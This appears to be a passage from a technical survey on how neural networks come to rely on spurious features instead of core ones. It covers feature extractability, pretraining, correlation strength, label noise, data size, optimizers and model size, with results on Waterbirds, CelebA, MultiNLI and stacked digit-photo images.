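Here $p_i(y_j \mid x_j)$ is the probability that the classifier trained on the first $i$ blocks assigns to the correct label. A label takes almost no bits to encode when the classifier confidently predicts it, and many when the classifier confidently predicts a different one.

Suppose there are 1,000 labels. For one feature, a classifier trained on 100 examples gives the correct label a probability of 99%. The first 100 labels take 100 bits and the remaining 900 take about 13, for a total of 113. For another feature, the classifier needs 500 examples to reach 99%, and the total is 507 bits. Both features can be decoded with the same confidence, but the first is more than four times as extractable.

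This method doesn't transmit the classifier, so it doesn't require counting the classifier's parameters. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) gives this as the reason the method suits fine-tuning, where the number of parameters is a poor measure of how complex the learned rule is.

The threshold of Marty and colleagues can also account for extractability. In the earlier example, the perfect rule took 2,000 more bits to describe than the 95% accurate one, and the learner switched to it after about 7,000 examples. If pretraining cut the difference to 100 bits, the learner would switch after about 350 examples. If pretraining made the perfect rule the shorter one, the learner would prefer it at any amount of data, even if both rules fitted every example.

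### Extractability and counterexamples in language models

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) starts from a puzzle about BERT, a pretrained language model. After fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence follows from another, BERT accepted "the judge followed the lawyer" as a consequence of "the lawyer followed the judge", because the two share all their words. It relied on word overlap even though 10% of the overlapping training pairs had a different label. Who did what to whom was a better guide to the label, and probes could recover it from BERT's representations with over 90% accuracy.

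They hypothesized that two quantities together predict which feature a model uses. The first is how extractable the core feature is relative to the spurious one, measured as the spurious feature's description length divided by the core feature's. The second is the share of training examples that contain the spurious feature without the core feature. Only these counterexamples provide evidence against the spurious feature during training.

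They first trained a small recurrent network from random weights on sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2, with a description length of about 0.4 thousand bits. The core feature varied:

| Core feature | Description length (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.29 |
| The sequence begins with a repeated number | 175.74 |
| Two neighboring numbers are equal | 242.20 |
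| The first and last numbers are equal | 397.64 |

Sending the 200,000 labels without a model would take 200,000 bits. The labels for the last two features took more because classifiers trained on the early blocks overfitted and made confident mistakes. When the core feature was the presence of a 1, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples were counterexamples, but it failed even with a large share of counterexamples when the core feature was whether the first and last numbers matched.

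Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned T5, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They generated the sentences from simple grammars, which let them pair a grammatical rule with a superficial cue. In one dataset, for example, the verb had to agree with its subject, and the correct sentences also tended to be longer. They used 20 such pairs, each with 2,000 training examples. For each pair, they recorded the smallest share of counterexamples at which the model became almost perfect.

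The models needed fewer counterexamples when the grammatical rule was more extractable relative to the cue. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Relative extractability usually predicted the outcome better than the extractability of either feature alone.

When the rule was more extractable than the cue, the models learned the rule even without counterexamples. The cue and the rule agreed perfectly in the training data, as the digit and the photograph do in the stacked images, but the models' decisions did not appear to depend on the cue. Perfect correlation is therefore harmful only if the spurious feature is the easier one for that model.

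When a cue is much more extractable than the rule, the result looks much like the failures on constructed images. BERT and T5 could learn every grammatical rule in isolation with over 99% accuracy, but such a cue could keep them from using the rule. Lovering and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning may not get a model to use a feature that pretraining has not already made extractable enough.

They also note that they did not show that extractability is the cause. They compared different pairs of features, whereas a causal test would keep the pair fixed and change the pretraining. Extractability is also close to the outcome it predicts, because they computed it by training all of the model's parameters. It therefore measures how quickly fine-tuning learns each feature alone. This speed is a useful predictor of which feature the model relies on when both are present, but the result is less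 surprising than a prediction from a frozen representation would be.

The pattern also appears under reinforcement learning, where a model learns from a score for its output instead of from correct labels. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews positively when a core feature was present in the prompt and negatively when it was not. In one task, the core feature was a rating above 6 out of 10 and the spurious feature was the word "review" before the rating. After training without counterexamples, GPT-2 earned more reward on prompts that separated the two features when the core feature was more extractable relative to the spurious one.

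As extractability fell across three of the tasks, the share of counterexamples needed for a high reward on prompts with only the spurious feature rose from 1% to 5% and then 50%. On the hardest of these tasks, a model trained with many counterexamples wrote negative text whatever the prompt, because it had learned not to rely on the spurious feature but had not learned the core one. Cruz and colleagues' results include only runs that earned a high reward on prompts with neither feature.

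### Learning the hard feature first

Changing the order in which a network learns features is a more controlled test of the view. In Lampinen and colleagues' parity experiment, learning the hard feature first narrowed the easy feature's lead in the last hidden layer but did not remove it.

That comparison may underestimate the hard feature, because a network can compute it in several ways. For example, it can compute the exclusive-or of two inputs by checking that at least one is on and that not both are, or by checking separately for each case where only one is on. These methods leave different intermediate results in the hidden layer. Lampinen and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on a wider set of hard features and counted the variation explained by every possible pattern of the relevant inputs (16 patterns for parity). When the network learned both features together, the easy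 one still explained much more variation. When it learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature explained slightly more.

The easy feature thus dominated partly because it was learned first, and pretraining can change that order. But each feature had its own output, so the two never competed to predict the same label. In Shah and colleagues' slab experiment, the features did compete, and starting from the hard solution only partly preserved it.

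*Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* suggests why a feature's strength in the representation might affect how much a model relies on it. In a small network trained on colored digits, 26 of the 32 units in the last hidden layer tracked color closely and only 4 tracked shape, even though shape was the better predictor. A final layer trained to get the widest margin with the smallest weights spreads its weight evenly over equally informative units, so a feature that occupies $d$ units gets $d$ times as much influence as a feature that occupies one. Pretraining that devoted more units to shape should make the final layer rely more on shape, although the paper did not test this.

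Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, worked out an exact version for a very simple model. In a diagonal linear network, each input feature passes through its own hidden weight and output weight, and the feature's overall weight comes from their product. They proved that fine-tuning such a network picks, from all the solutions that fit the data, the one with the smallest total penalty. Each feature has its own penalty, which falls as the following quantity rises:

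$$\sqrt{k} = 2c(1+\lambda)\left(1+\sqrt{1+(\beta/c)^2}\right) + \gamma^2 .$$

Here $\beta$ is the feature's weight at the end of pretraining, $c$ is the overall size of the weights before pretraining, $\lambda$ compares the initial sizes of the two layers, and $\gamma$ is the size of the new output weights at the start of fine-tuning. A feature that the network used in pretraining has a large $\beta$, so the network can easily use it again.

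When two features always take the same value in the fine-tuning data, the formula implies that the solution with the smallest penalty divides the weight between them in proportion to $\sqrt{k}$. With $c = 0.01$, $\lambda = 0$ and $\gamma = 0$, a feature with a pretrained weight of 1 has $\sqrt{k} \approx 2.02$ and an unused one has 0.04, so the pretrained feature gets about 50 times as much weight. Without pretraining, the two would get equal weight.

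In this theory, pretraining can decide which feature is easy, but it does not always do so. If $\gamma$ is large, the last term dominates the others and every feature has nearly the same penalty. The same happens as $\lambda$ approaches −1. Anguita and colleagues describe four regimes, which differ in whether fine-tuning depends on pretraining and whether it continues to learn features. In two of them, fine-tuning does not depend on pretraining. Their experiments showed that the same initialization settings affected accuracy in ResNets and transformers, but did not include a spurious feature.

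For language, *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) gives a theoretical account of why pretraining a model to fill in missing words makes it more robust to single words that happen to predict the label. It conjectures that models trained from scratch lack this robustness because of simplicity bias.

### Pretrained models on Waterbirds, CelebA and text

Izmailov and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on images. They fine-tuned 78 models on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA, covering convolutional networks and vision transformers with several kinds of pretraining. To see how much each model learned from the benchmark itself, they refitted its final layer before and after fine-tuning the other layers.

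For most models, fine-tuning on Waterbirds added little. An ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 had a worst-group accuracy of 88.2% with only its last layer fitted and 92.9% after training the full network and refitting that layer. For ConvNext Large, a newer convolutional network pretrained on the larger ImageNet-22k, the figures were 94% and 94.3%. On CelebA, the largest ConvNext reached 88.3% with only its last layer trained on CelebA images, while the best fully trained model reached 92.2%.

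The starting weights mattered much more. Izmailov and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 from random weights and from four kinds of ImageNet pretraining, three of which used no labels. The randomly initialized network was far behind the pretrained ones on Waterbirds. It trailed by much less on CelebA, which fits the suspicion that hair color is easy to learn from any starting point. Pretraining with labels worked best, and the methods without labels came close.

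These scores measure how well a linear classifier can recover the core feature, not whether the fine-tuned model relies on it. On Waterbirds, better pretraining improved both, and one ConvNext Large reached 88.9% with its original final layer. On CelebA, no model exceeded 51% with its original final layer. The best was a ResNet-101 with ordinary ImageNet pretraining, while the largest ConvNext was more accurate on average but worse on blond men. The final layer still used gender even when hair color was easy to read from the representation.

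Across both datasets, worst-group accuracy after the refit rose almost linearly with average accuracy, so pretraining could be improving all features together without changing their order. The clearest sign of a change in order comes from text. On MultiNLI, Izmailov and colleagues measured a linear classifier's worst-group accuracy at recovering two features after training, the relation between the sentences and the presence of negation words.

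| Network | Worst-group accuracy, original final layer | Relation between sentences, after refit | Presence of negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, random start | 26.0% | 45.4% | 94.9% |
| BERT-Base, pretrained | 66.1% | 73.8% | 83.6% |
| DeBERTa-Large, pretrained | 81.2% | 84.8% | 68.3% |

In the network that started from random weights, negation could be decoded almost perfectly, but the relation between sentences could barely be decoded. In DeBERTa-Large, a stronger pretrained model, the relation was easier to decode than negation. Chance accuracy is 50% for negation and 33% for the three possible relations, so the different numbers of classes do not explain the reversal.

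The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of pretraining, because DeBERTa-Large also differs from BERT-Base in size and architecture. The randomly initialized BERT trained for only five passes with a low learning rate and averaged just 59.1%, so longer training might have taught it more. But a shortage of examples is a less likely explanation here than on Waterbirds, because MultiNLI has about 206,000 training pairs.

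Pretraining had also not made the core feature easy to decode from BERT-Base. Before fine-tuning, a refit recovered the relation between sentences only 37.4% of the time in the worst group, which is hardly better than guessing. Fine-tuning raised this to 73.8%, while a network trained from random weights on the same pairs reached 45.4%. Pretraining can therefore make a feature much easier to learn even when the feature is almost undecodable at the start. This is a good reason to measure extractability by how fast a network learns a feature as well as by how well a probe decodes it from the frozen representation.

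### Whether Waterbirds flatters pretraining

ImageNet-22k includes many of the bird types in Waterbirds as classes. A model pretrained on it has in effect already been trained to recognize the core feature, and Izmailov and colleagues say that its high score is no surprise. Ordinary ImageNet also includes birds, so the ResNet-50 result has the same weakness to a lesser degree. A fairer test would use a core feature that is absent from the pretraining data.

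Izmailov and colleagues trained 40 models on each of two such datasets, whose images look little like ImageNet photographs. One contains satellite images in 62 categories of building and land use, and its spurious feature is the region of the world. The other contains chest X-rays, in which the model must detect a collapsed lung. Many patients with this condition already have a chest drain, a tube that treats it, and networks use the tube as a shortcut.

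On both datasets, training on the target images improved every model's refitted score, so the models had to learn useful features that ImageNet had not supplied. The objection is right to this extent, and the tiny gain on Waterbirds, from 94% to 94.3%, is better evidence about birds than about pretraining in general.

Pretraining still helped on the satellite images. A ResNet-50 trained from random weights was not competitive, even with about 77,000 training images, 16 times as many as Waterbirds. ImageNet weights can therefore make a core feature easier to learn even when the pretraining data contains nothing like it. But final scores were much lower than on Waterbirds. The pretrained ResNet-50 reached 41.6% in the worst region after the refit, and the best model, a small ConvNext, reached 50.6%.

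The two datasets are a poor test of whether pretraining changes which of two features a model relies on. In the satellite data, Africa and Oceania each supply only 2% of the training images, and the test images are from later years, so a model could do badly there without using region as a shortcut. In the X-rays, no healthy patient has a chest drain, so a drain is a reliable sign of the disease and a model has no reason to ignore it. The researchers also could not build a balanced set for the refit, and the refit raised the worst-group AUC only from 68.8% to 71.6%.

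### Digits and photographs with pretrained weights

Stacked images allow a more direct test of this view, because we already know which feature is easier to learn from random weights. *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* compares several initializations on ten classes of digit-and-photograph pairs, but they are all either random weights or weights from earlier stages of training on the same pairs, so it does not test the effect of pretraining on a broader dataset.

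After training from random weights, the network was 51.9% accurate when the researchers replaced the digit's features with an average over all digits, so that only the photograph could help. Refitting the final layer on the same pairs and then training all layers again raised this to just 53.3%. Existing weights do not stop the network from neglecting the hard feature if they come from data with the same correlation. The earlier training must have rewarded learning about trucks.

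Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, ran the experiment with a ResNet-50 pretrained without labels on a broader dataset, ImageNet. They trained it on ten classes of images, each a digit stacked with a photograph, and the digit matched the photograph in 95%, 99% or 100% of them. In the test, the digits were random and the photographs came from a different dataset, STL10, so a network that used only digits would score 10%.

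| Training | 95% match | 99% match | 100% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, from random weights | 18.2% | 12.0% | 10.6% |
| All layers, from pretrained weights | 60.2% | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| Final layer only, pretrained weights frozen | 79.1% | 78.6% | 77.0% |
| Final layer first, then all layers, pretrained | 84.2% | 78.1% | 75.5% |

The clearest evidence comes from the figures at 100%, where the training data gave no reason to prefer the photograph. A network trained from random weights ignored the photograph, as Shah and colleagues' networks had. But a linear classifier on the frozen pretrained network classified 77.0% of the photographs correctly when the digits were random. It also used the digits, since its accuracy rose to 95.1% on the same kind of photographs when the digits matched. Pretraining had made the photograph the main feature for this classifier, whereas the network trained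 from random weights relied on the digits.

Updating all the layers undid most of that advantage. Accuracy fell from 77.0% to 27.0%, still above the 10.6% from random weights. The starting weights were the same in both cases, so they cannot have decided the outcome alone. A feature's difficulty depends on the feature, the starting weights, and how much of the network can change during training.

Trivedi and colleagues explain part of this by feature distortion, an idea from earlier work. Fine-tuning changes the features that the training images activate but not others, which can make a good representation work less well on unfamiliar images. Fitting the final layer first reduces the damage because the network then starts close to a solution, so its earlier layers need to change less. At a 95% match, fitting the final layer and then fine-tuning did better than the frozen network, so moderate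 changes to the features can help when some training images break the correlation. At 99% and 100%, these changes made the network rely slightly more on digits.

These scores measure only which features the networks rely on. Trivedi and colleagues did not refit the final layers of the fully fine-tuned networks on images with random digits. The fall from 77.0% to 27.0% could therefore mean either that fine-tuning erased information about the photographs or only that the final layer stopped using it.

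They also compared the methods on more natural data, with mixed results. A network that learned to classify sketches was 80.1% accurate on paintings, clip art and photographs when its pretrained layers were frozen, but only 45.2% accurate when all layers were trainable. Full fine-tuning was also less accurate on sketches, at 76.1% against 89.1%, so a shortcut that fails only on new styles cannot explain the whole loss. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on STL10, full fine-tuning was more accurate, at 89.6% against 81.9%.

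## What determines whether the hard feature is lost

Correlation strength helps determine whether a network loses a hard feature. In stacked images, mismatching just 1% of the digits made the photographs almost fully decodable. The difficulty gap between the two features, the noise in each and the amount of training data also matter. Experiments show that the learning rate and optimizer affect the outcome too.

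### Correlation strength

At the start of training, a feature's influence on a network grows in proportion to two things: how strongly the network responds to it and how well it agrees with the label. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training examples in which the spurious feature matches the label, and suppose that the core feature always matches. If a match counts as +1 and a mismatch as −1, the core feature's average agreement is 1 and the spurious feature's is $\alpha - (1-\alpha) = 2\alpha - 1$. The spurious feature therefore leads when

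$$\beta_s\,(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c ,$$

where $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ are the strengths of the spurious and core features.

Suppose the spurious feature has strength 1 and the core feature has strength 0.5. The left side is 0.9 at $\alpha = 0.95$, so the spurious feature leads, but it falls to 0.4 at $\alpha = 0.7$, where the core feature leads. The switch happens at $\alpha = 0.75$.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, proved that when this condition holds, a linearized network goes through an early period in which it tends to misclassify the examples that break the correlation. They also trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and recorded its scores for images of landbirds on land, for the birds alone, and for the backgrounds alone. The background scores settled much faster than the bird scores. Because backgrounds match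 the label in 95% of Waterbirds images, a background only 11% stronger than the bird would satisfy the condition, but Fazla and Hashemi did not measure the two strengths. Their theorem also covers only early training, so a feature that starts slowly may still catch up.

*Complexity Matters* gives an estimate of how long that takes. Suppose a network has learned the spurious feature as well as possible and nothing else. It then gives its answers a probability of $\alpha$, so its error is $1-\alpha$ on matching examples and $\alpha$ on mismatched ones. Weighting each error by the share of examples it applies to gives a total training signal of $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$ for the core feature. Without any correlation, the signal would be ½. The ratio of the two is $4\alpha(1-\alpha)$:

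| Spurious feature matches the label | Gradient toward the core feature, relative to no correlation | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.84 | 1.2 times |
| 80% | 0.64 | 1.6 times |
| 90% | 0.36 | 2.8 times |
| 95% | 0.19 | 5.3 times |
| 99% | 0.04 | 25 times |
| 99.9% | 0.004 | 250 times |

The researchers tested this on strings of +1s and −1s, with the core feature in one group of inputs and the spurious feature in another. They trained a small network on an unlimited supply of new strings. The time it needed to learn the core feature barely changed up to a correlation of about 80%, then rose steeply. Even at 99%, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly. On this account, an imperfect correlation delays the hard feature, and the network fails to learn it only if training ends or the data run out first.

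LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that the delay can be severe in a similar problem. They studied a network with one hidden layer, trained in the ordinary way on long strings. The label was the exclusive-or of two inputs, and a third input usually matched the label. The weights on the third input grow exponentially fast, which produces large margins on the matching examples. These margins then slow all further learning while the weights for the exclusive-or are still small. After about as much training as the network would need to learn the exclusive-or alone, its accuracy approaches 100% on matching examples and 0% on mismatched ones.

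The proof requires the share of mismatched examples to shrink toward zero as the strings get longer. When LaBonte and Muthukumar kept this share constant, they found preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the exclusive-or, which agrees with *Complexity Matters*.

Even with a perfect correlation, a network may lose only part of a hard feature. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* describes a network trained on photographs of cars, cats, trucks and dogs, each stacked with a digit. One digit always accompanied cars and cats, and another always accompanied trucks and dogs. The network could use the digit to tell cars from trucks, but it needed the photograph to tell cars from cats. When the researchers paired digits and photographs freely in the test, the network still told vehicles from animals 96.8% of the time, but it chose the exact class only 49.2% of the time.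 Refitting the final layer raised exact-class accuracy to 68.1%, compared with 87.8% for a network trained on the photographs alone.

These figures imply that when the refitted network correctly classified a photograph as a vehicle or an animal, it also identified which vehicle or animal about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 89% for the network trained on photographs alone. The refitted network had thus learned to distinguish vehicles from animals, which required the photograph, but had learned much less about the differences within each group, which the digit made redundant.

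### The difficulty gap

In the condition above, the correlation factor is at most 1, but the ratio of the two strengths has no upper limit, so a large enough difficulty gap can give the spurious feature the lead at almost any correlation above 50%. *Complexity Matters* derives a condition of the same form for parities. Parities with more inputs are harder to learn, and their gradients at the start of training shrink exponentially with the number of inputs.

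In experiments, networks took longer to learn the core feature when the spurious feature was easier. Even a spurious feature almost as hard as the core one slowed learning considerably. In tests on stacked images, the core feature was whether the image showed a car or a truck. The spurious feature, which had a 95% correlation with it, was which of two digits (0 or 1, or 7 or 9) or two garments (dress or coat) appeared. Spurious pairs that were harder to tell apart reduced final accuracy on cars and trucks less.

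Networks with ImageNet weights relied little on the spurious feature at any of these difficulties or correlation strengths, which supports the view that pretraining can change the gap. But pretraining does not always prevent this reliance. Trivedi and colleagues' pretrained networks, which sorted photographs into ten classes, relied heavily on the digits after full fine-tuning.

Whether a network learns the easy feature first and the hard one later, as in the usual account of simplicity bias, also depends on the kind of feature. When the features were parities, which give no information about the label until the network has found all of their inputs, networks learned the spurious feature first and the core one much later. The researchers also tested staircase functions, which take the sign of a sum of terms such as $x_1$, $x_1x_2$ and $x_1x_2x_3$. The first term alone helps predict the label,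 and each term makes the next one easier to find. With staircases, networks learned both features at the same time. The researchers argue that staircases resemble real images more closely than parities do, because their loss curves look more like those of real datasets.

This matters for correction methods such as Just Train Twice, which trains a network briefly, assumes that the examples the network gets wrong are the ones that break the correlation, and gives those examples more weight in a second round of training. The method identified these exceptions well for parities. For staircases and a harder set of stacked images, the examples that were both selected and true exceptions always made up less than half of the two groups combined. The second round did not improve worst-group accuracy.

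Learning the core feature did not remove the spurious one either. At high correlations, the spurious feature remained decodable even after long training, and it faded only when the correlation was as low as 60%. Mostly separate sets of neurons carried the two features. On Waterbirds, a classifier refitted to recognize birds relied on 135 neurons and one refitted to recognize backgrounds relied on 72, with 6 in common. On CelebA, the classifier for hair color relied on 149 neurons and the one for gender relied on 134, with 12 in common.

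The same refits show how decodable each feature was, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Dataset | Core feature | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Digits joined to photographs | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Waterbirds | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| CelebA | 0.81 | 0.58 |

The spurious feature was clearly more decodable only in the constructed dataset. In CelebA, hair color was more decodable than gender. This finding is more reliable than Tiwari and Shenoy's opposite result because it comes from balanced images. Decodability after training is still only an indirect measure of difficulty, because it does not show how quickly the network learned each feature.

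### Noise in each feature

The calculations so far assume that the core feature always gives the right label. Ye and colleagues' theory of why flipped labels cause harm covers the case where it does not. Core noise is the part of the label that the core feature cannot explain, for example because an annotator made a mistake. Spurious noise is the part that the spurious feature cannot explain.

They analyzed a two-layer linear network that predicts a number from both features, with unlimited data. If the core and spurious noise have standard deviations $\eta_c$ and $\eta_s$, training loss is lowest when the core feature receives this share of the weight:

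$$\frac{\eta_s^2}{\eta_c^2+\eta_s^2}.$$

The share is 80% if the core feature is half as noisy as the spurious one, 50% if they are equally noisy, and 20% if the core feature is twice as noisy.

Refitting the final layer cannot always correct a low share, because the network compresses its input into fewer values and may store the two features as a mixture. To recover a core feature that makes up only 20% of the mixture, the new final layer has to scale the mixture up, which also amplifies the spurious part. Ye and colleagues proved that if the core feature's noise level $\eta_c$ is lower than the spurious feature's $\eta_s$, the error after refitting eventually comes within a factor of $1+\eta_c^2/\eta_s^2$ of the lowest possible error, or 1.25 when the core feature is half as noisy. If the core feature is noisier, the error can remain many times the lowest possible, however long training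 continues.

Waterbirds follows this rule closely, since fine-tuning began to do harm at 6% core noise, just above the background's 5% spurious noise. In CelebA, gender and hair color disagreed in 42% of the original images, so Ye and colleagues removed many of the dark-haired women to lower the disagreement to 6%. Fine-tuning improved worst-group accuracy after the refit by 2.5 points with clean labels and by 0.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong. It never did harm, even at 10% label noise, where the core feature was noisier than the spurious one, so the threshold is less exact for CelebA.

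Their remedy, Freeze then Train, selects the most prominent directions in the pretrained representation without using labels, freezes them and trains the remaining features as usual. On Waterbirds with 10% of labels wrong, it reached 92.4% worst-group accuracy after refitting, compared with 87.6% for standard fine-tuning. This gain is also evidence that fine-tuning had weakened useful features. With clean labels, standard fine-tuning was slightly better, at 95.0% compared with 94.5%.

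Unmodified CelebA should be safe from this problem, because the hair labels would have to be wrong in more than 42% of images before they were noisier than gender. A natural dataset is more at risk if people disagree about the label but a spurious cue is almost always present, as might happen when a hospital's scanner marks follow a doubtful diagnosis.

### Amount of data

More examples give a network more exceptions to learn from and make those exceptions harder to memorize. In *Complexity Matters*, networks that could eventually learn a parity from unlimited data often failed with a fixed set. With 20,000 strings, the outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights, and many runs never learned the core feature well.

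In the compression theory of Marty and colleagues, a network switches to a more complex rule once there are enough examples for the rule's greater accuracy to make up for its longer description. They tested this by training small, randomly initialized networks to classify handwritten digits as below 5 or not. The digit always gave the right answer, while its color did so 75% of the time. To estimate the description length of each rule, they trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative and recorded how many examples the networks needed to learn it. They then trained new networks on datasets of many sizes and shuffled one feature at a time to see which one each network relied on. Networks trained on little data relied on color, while those trained on more data relied on the digit.

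A second experiment shows that more data can also make a network less reliable. The digit now matched the label only 85% of the time. Color alone did not predict the label, because the images came from two sources that paired colors with labels in opposite ways. Each image also had one of 100 pixel patterns along its edge, 50 for each source. A network that memorized all 100 patterns could identify the source, interpret the color correctly and classify every image. The networks relied on the digit when trained on a moderate amount of data, but with more data they switched to the patterns, which would fail on images from a new source.

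Marty and colleagues repeated both experiments with different amounts of noise and different numbers of patterns. The dataset sizes at which the networks switched correlated with the predicted sizes at 0.976, but the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden jump. The theory covers only which feature the networks rely on, so it does not establish whether the neglected feature was still decodable. The experiments used only one small network on simple images, partly because estimating the cost of a rule requires training many networks.

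The theory offers a rough explanation of why Waterbirds is difficult from random weights. At 0.29 bits per image, encoding the errors of the background rule takes about 1,400 bits for the whole training set. A network should switch to the bird only if describing a bird takes at most 1,400 more bits than describing a background. Nobody has measured that difference, but the limit is low for a task with many species and poses. Chew and Wang's refitted networks classified 73.3% of the mismatched birds correctly, so *Complexity Matters* overstates the problem when it says that networks trained on Waterbirds from random weights entirely fail to learn the core feature.

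### Learning rate and optimizer

Networks trained on the same data can learn different features if the training procedure changes. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, until training became unstable. Higher rates made networks more accurate on test data without the spurious correlation, including colored digits and digits joined to photographs. They also raised the worst-group accuracy of a pretrained transformer on CelebA and Waterbirds. In the constructed datasets, neurons in the last hidden layer responded more selectively to the core feature, so higher rates changed more than the output layer.

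The proposed explanation is that large updates quickly make a network very confident, so while it relies on the spurious feature, it is confidently wrong about the exceptions. Suppose 5% of the examples are exceptions and the network gives every example a score of size 1. The exceptions then supply about 13% of the total gradient. If the scores grow to size 5, the exceptions supply about 89%. With a small learning rate, the network can instead memorize the exceptions one by one while it keeps using the spurious feature. In line with this, networks did better on test data without the correlation when the exceptions' share of the loss peaked at a higher value.

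The optimizer also affects whether the hard feature is lost. Plain stochastic gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, so a feature with a weak gradient develops slowly. Adam, the most common optimizer for large models, divides each update by the recent size of that weight's gradients, which helps weaker features develop. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied data points in which one coordinate nearly separated the classes and a second improved the separation. They proved that gradient descent uses only the first coordinate, while a simplified form of Adam uses both.

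In experiments, Adam gave better worst-group accuracy than stochastic gradient descent on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. On digits joined to photographs, it also made the photographs more decodable. The second result is more important because it means the optimizer can affect how well a network represents a hard feature, as well as how much weight the feature gets.

Adam's advantage may depend on the task. Vasudeva and colleagues also found that Adam learned the core feature better on a staircase function. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) points out that the first term of a staircase provides an easy starting point for learning, which a strict parity lacks.

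Making a network learn its features at similar speeds can even do harm. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, each handwritten digit came with a bright pixel whose position also gave the answer. Networks trained with stochastic gradient descent relied more on the digit, and those trained with Muon relied more on the pixel. The advantage shifted to Muon as the pixel got brighter, because stochastic gradient descent favored whichever feature was stronger. Muon learned both at similar speeds, which helped only when the pixel would otherwise have dominated.

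### How the datasets compare

| | Digits joined to photographs | Waterbirds | CelebA | Spawrious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious feature matches the label | 100% originally, 95% or 99% in later versions | 95% | 58% overall, but almost no blond men | 87% to 97%, or always between pairs of breeds |
| Difficulty gap | Large from random weights | Background leads early in training; size of gap not measured | Possibly reversed; not measured directly | Not measured in these studies |
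| Core noise | None added | Nominally 0% | Not measured | Not measured in these studies |
| Training images | 50,000 originally | 4,795 | 162,770 | Up to 152,064 in the full dataset |
| Data needed to switch features | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured in these studies |

Only the original stacked images combine a perfect correlation with a large difficulty gap. Waterbirds has a strong correlation and little data, so it is the natural-looking dataset most likely to produce a real loss of the hard feature when a model is trained from random weights. Its clean labels make that loss less likely, and pretraining removes much of the difficulty of learning the hard feature.

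Models trained on CelebA seem unlikely to lose hair color, the core feature. Gender matches hair color in 58% of examples, so gender would have to be more than six times as strong as hair color to lead at the start of training. This calculation assumes mismatches are equally common for both hair colors, so it understates how well gender predicts that a blond person is a woman. Even so, the evidence that hair color is easier to decode suggests that CelebA's low worst-group accuracy comes mainly from how the final layer weights the features.

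In the many-to-many splits of Spawrious, the backgrounds can separate some pairs of classes but not others, like the digits in the images of cars, cats, trucks and dogs. A network trained from random weights might therefore learn to tell bulldogs from dachshunds, which share the same backgrounds, but lose much of the difference between bulldogs and labradors, which have different ones. Probes for each pair of breeds, fitted on images whose backgrounds are unrelated to breed, would show whether this happens and whether pretraining prevents it.

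## Whether larger pretrained vision models still rely on spurious features

Most of the pretrained networks in the experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA were ResNet-50s with about 25 million parameters, pretrained on about a million photographs. Some newer image models are more than a hundred times larger and were trained on billions of captioned images. Scale might make models rely less on spurious features in general, or it might only change which ones they rely on.

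### Opposite findings on model size

Larger models can do worse on rare groups. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found this on both CelebA and Waterbirds in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. On CelebA, they trained a small ResNet at widths from 1 to 96. The narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of its worst group and the widest ones more than 60%, although average error fell with width. On Waterbirds, they passed each image through a frozen, pretrained ResNet-18, computed from 1 to 10,000 random combinations of its output, and fitted a linear classifier to them. Worst-group error was 26.6% with 90 combinations, and at least 42.4% when there were enough combinations to fit every training image.

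Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, found that increasing model size did not hurt worst-group performance. They varied the depth and width of several image networks and of BERT, starting from both pretrained and random weights. Larger pretrained models did steadily better on the worst groups of Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet-152 had about 18% less worst-group error than a pretrained ResNet-18. Size made almost no difference on CelebA or for networks that started from random weights.

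Most of the disagreement comes from the loss. Pham and colleagues used standard training, while Sagawa and colleagues weighted each example in inverse proportion to the size of its group. A small model cannot fit every training image, so this weighting pushes it toward a rule that also works for the rare groups. A large model can memorize the rare images instead. The theory in the 2020 paper shows that once a linear classifier can separate the training data, weighted training approaches the same solution as standard training, which did badly at every size in that paper's experiments. The larger models had therefore lost the benefit of the weighting, so their results are little evidence about the effect of size under standard training.

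Pretraining explains less of the conflict, because larger models did worse on Waterbirds even with pretrained features. When Pham and colleagues repeated that setup with the standard loss, worst-group error fell slightly with size and leveled off at about 50%. Pretraining does seem to affect whether size helps, since only the pretrained models improved. But larger networks also learn better features during pretraining, so the improvement may come from better features for recognizing birds.

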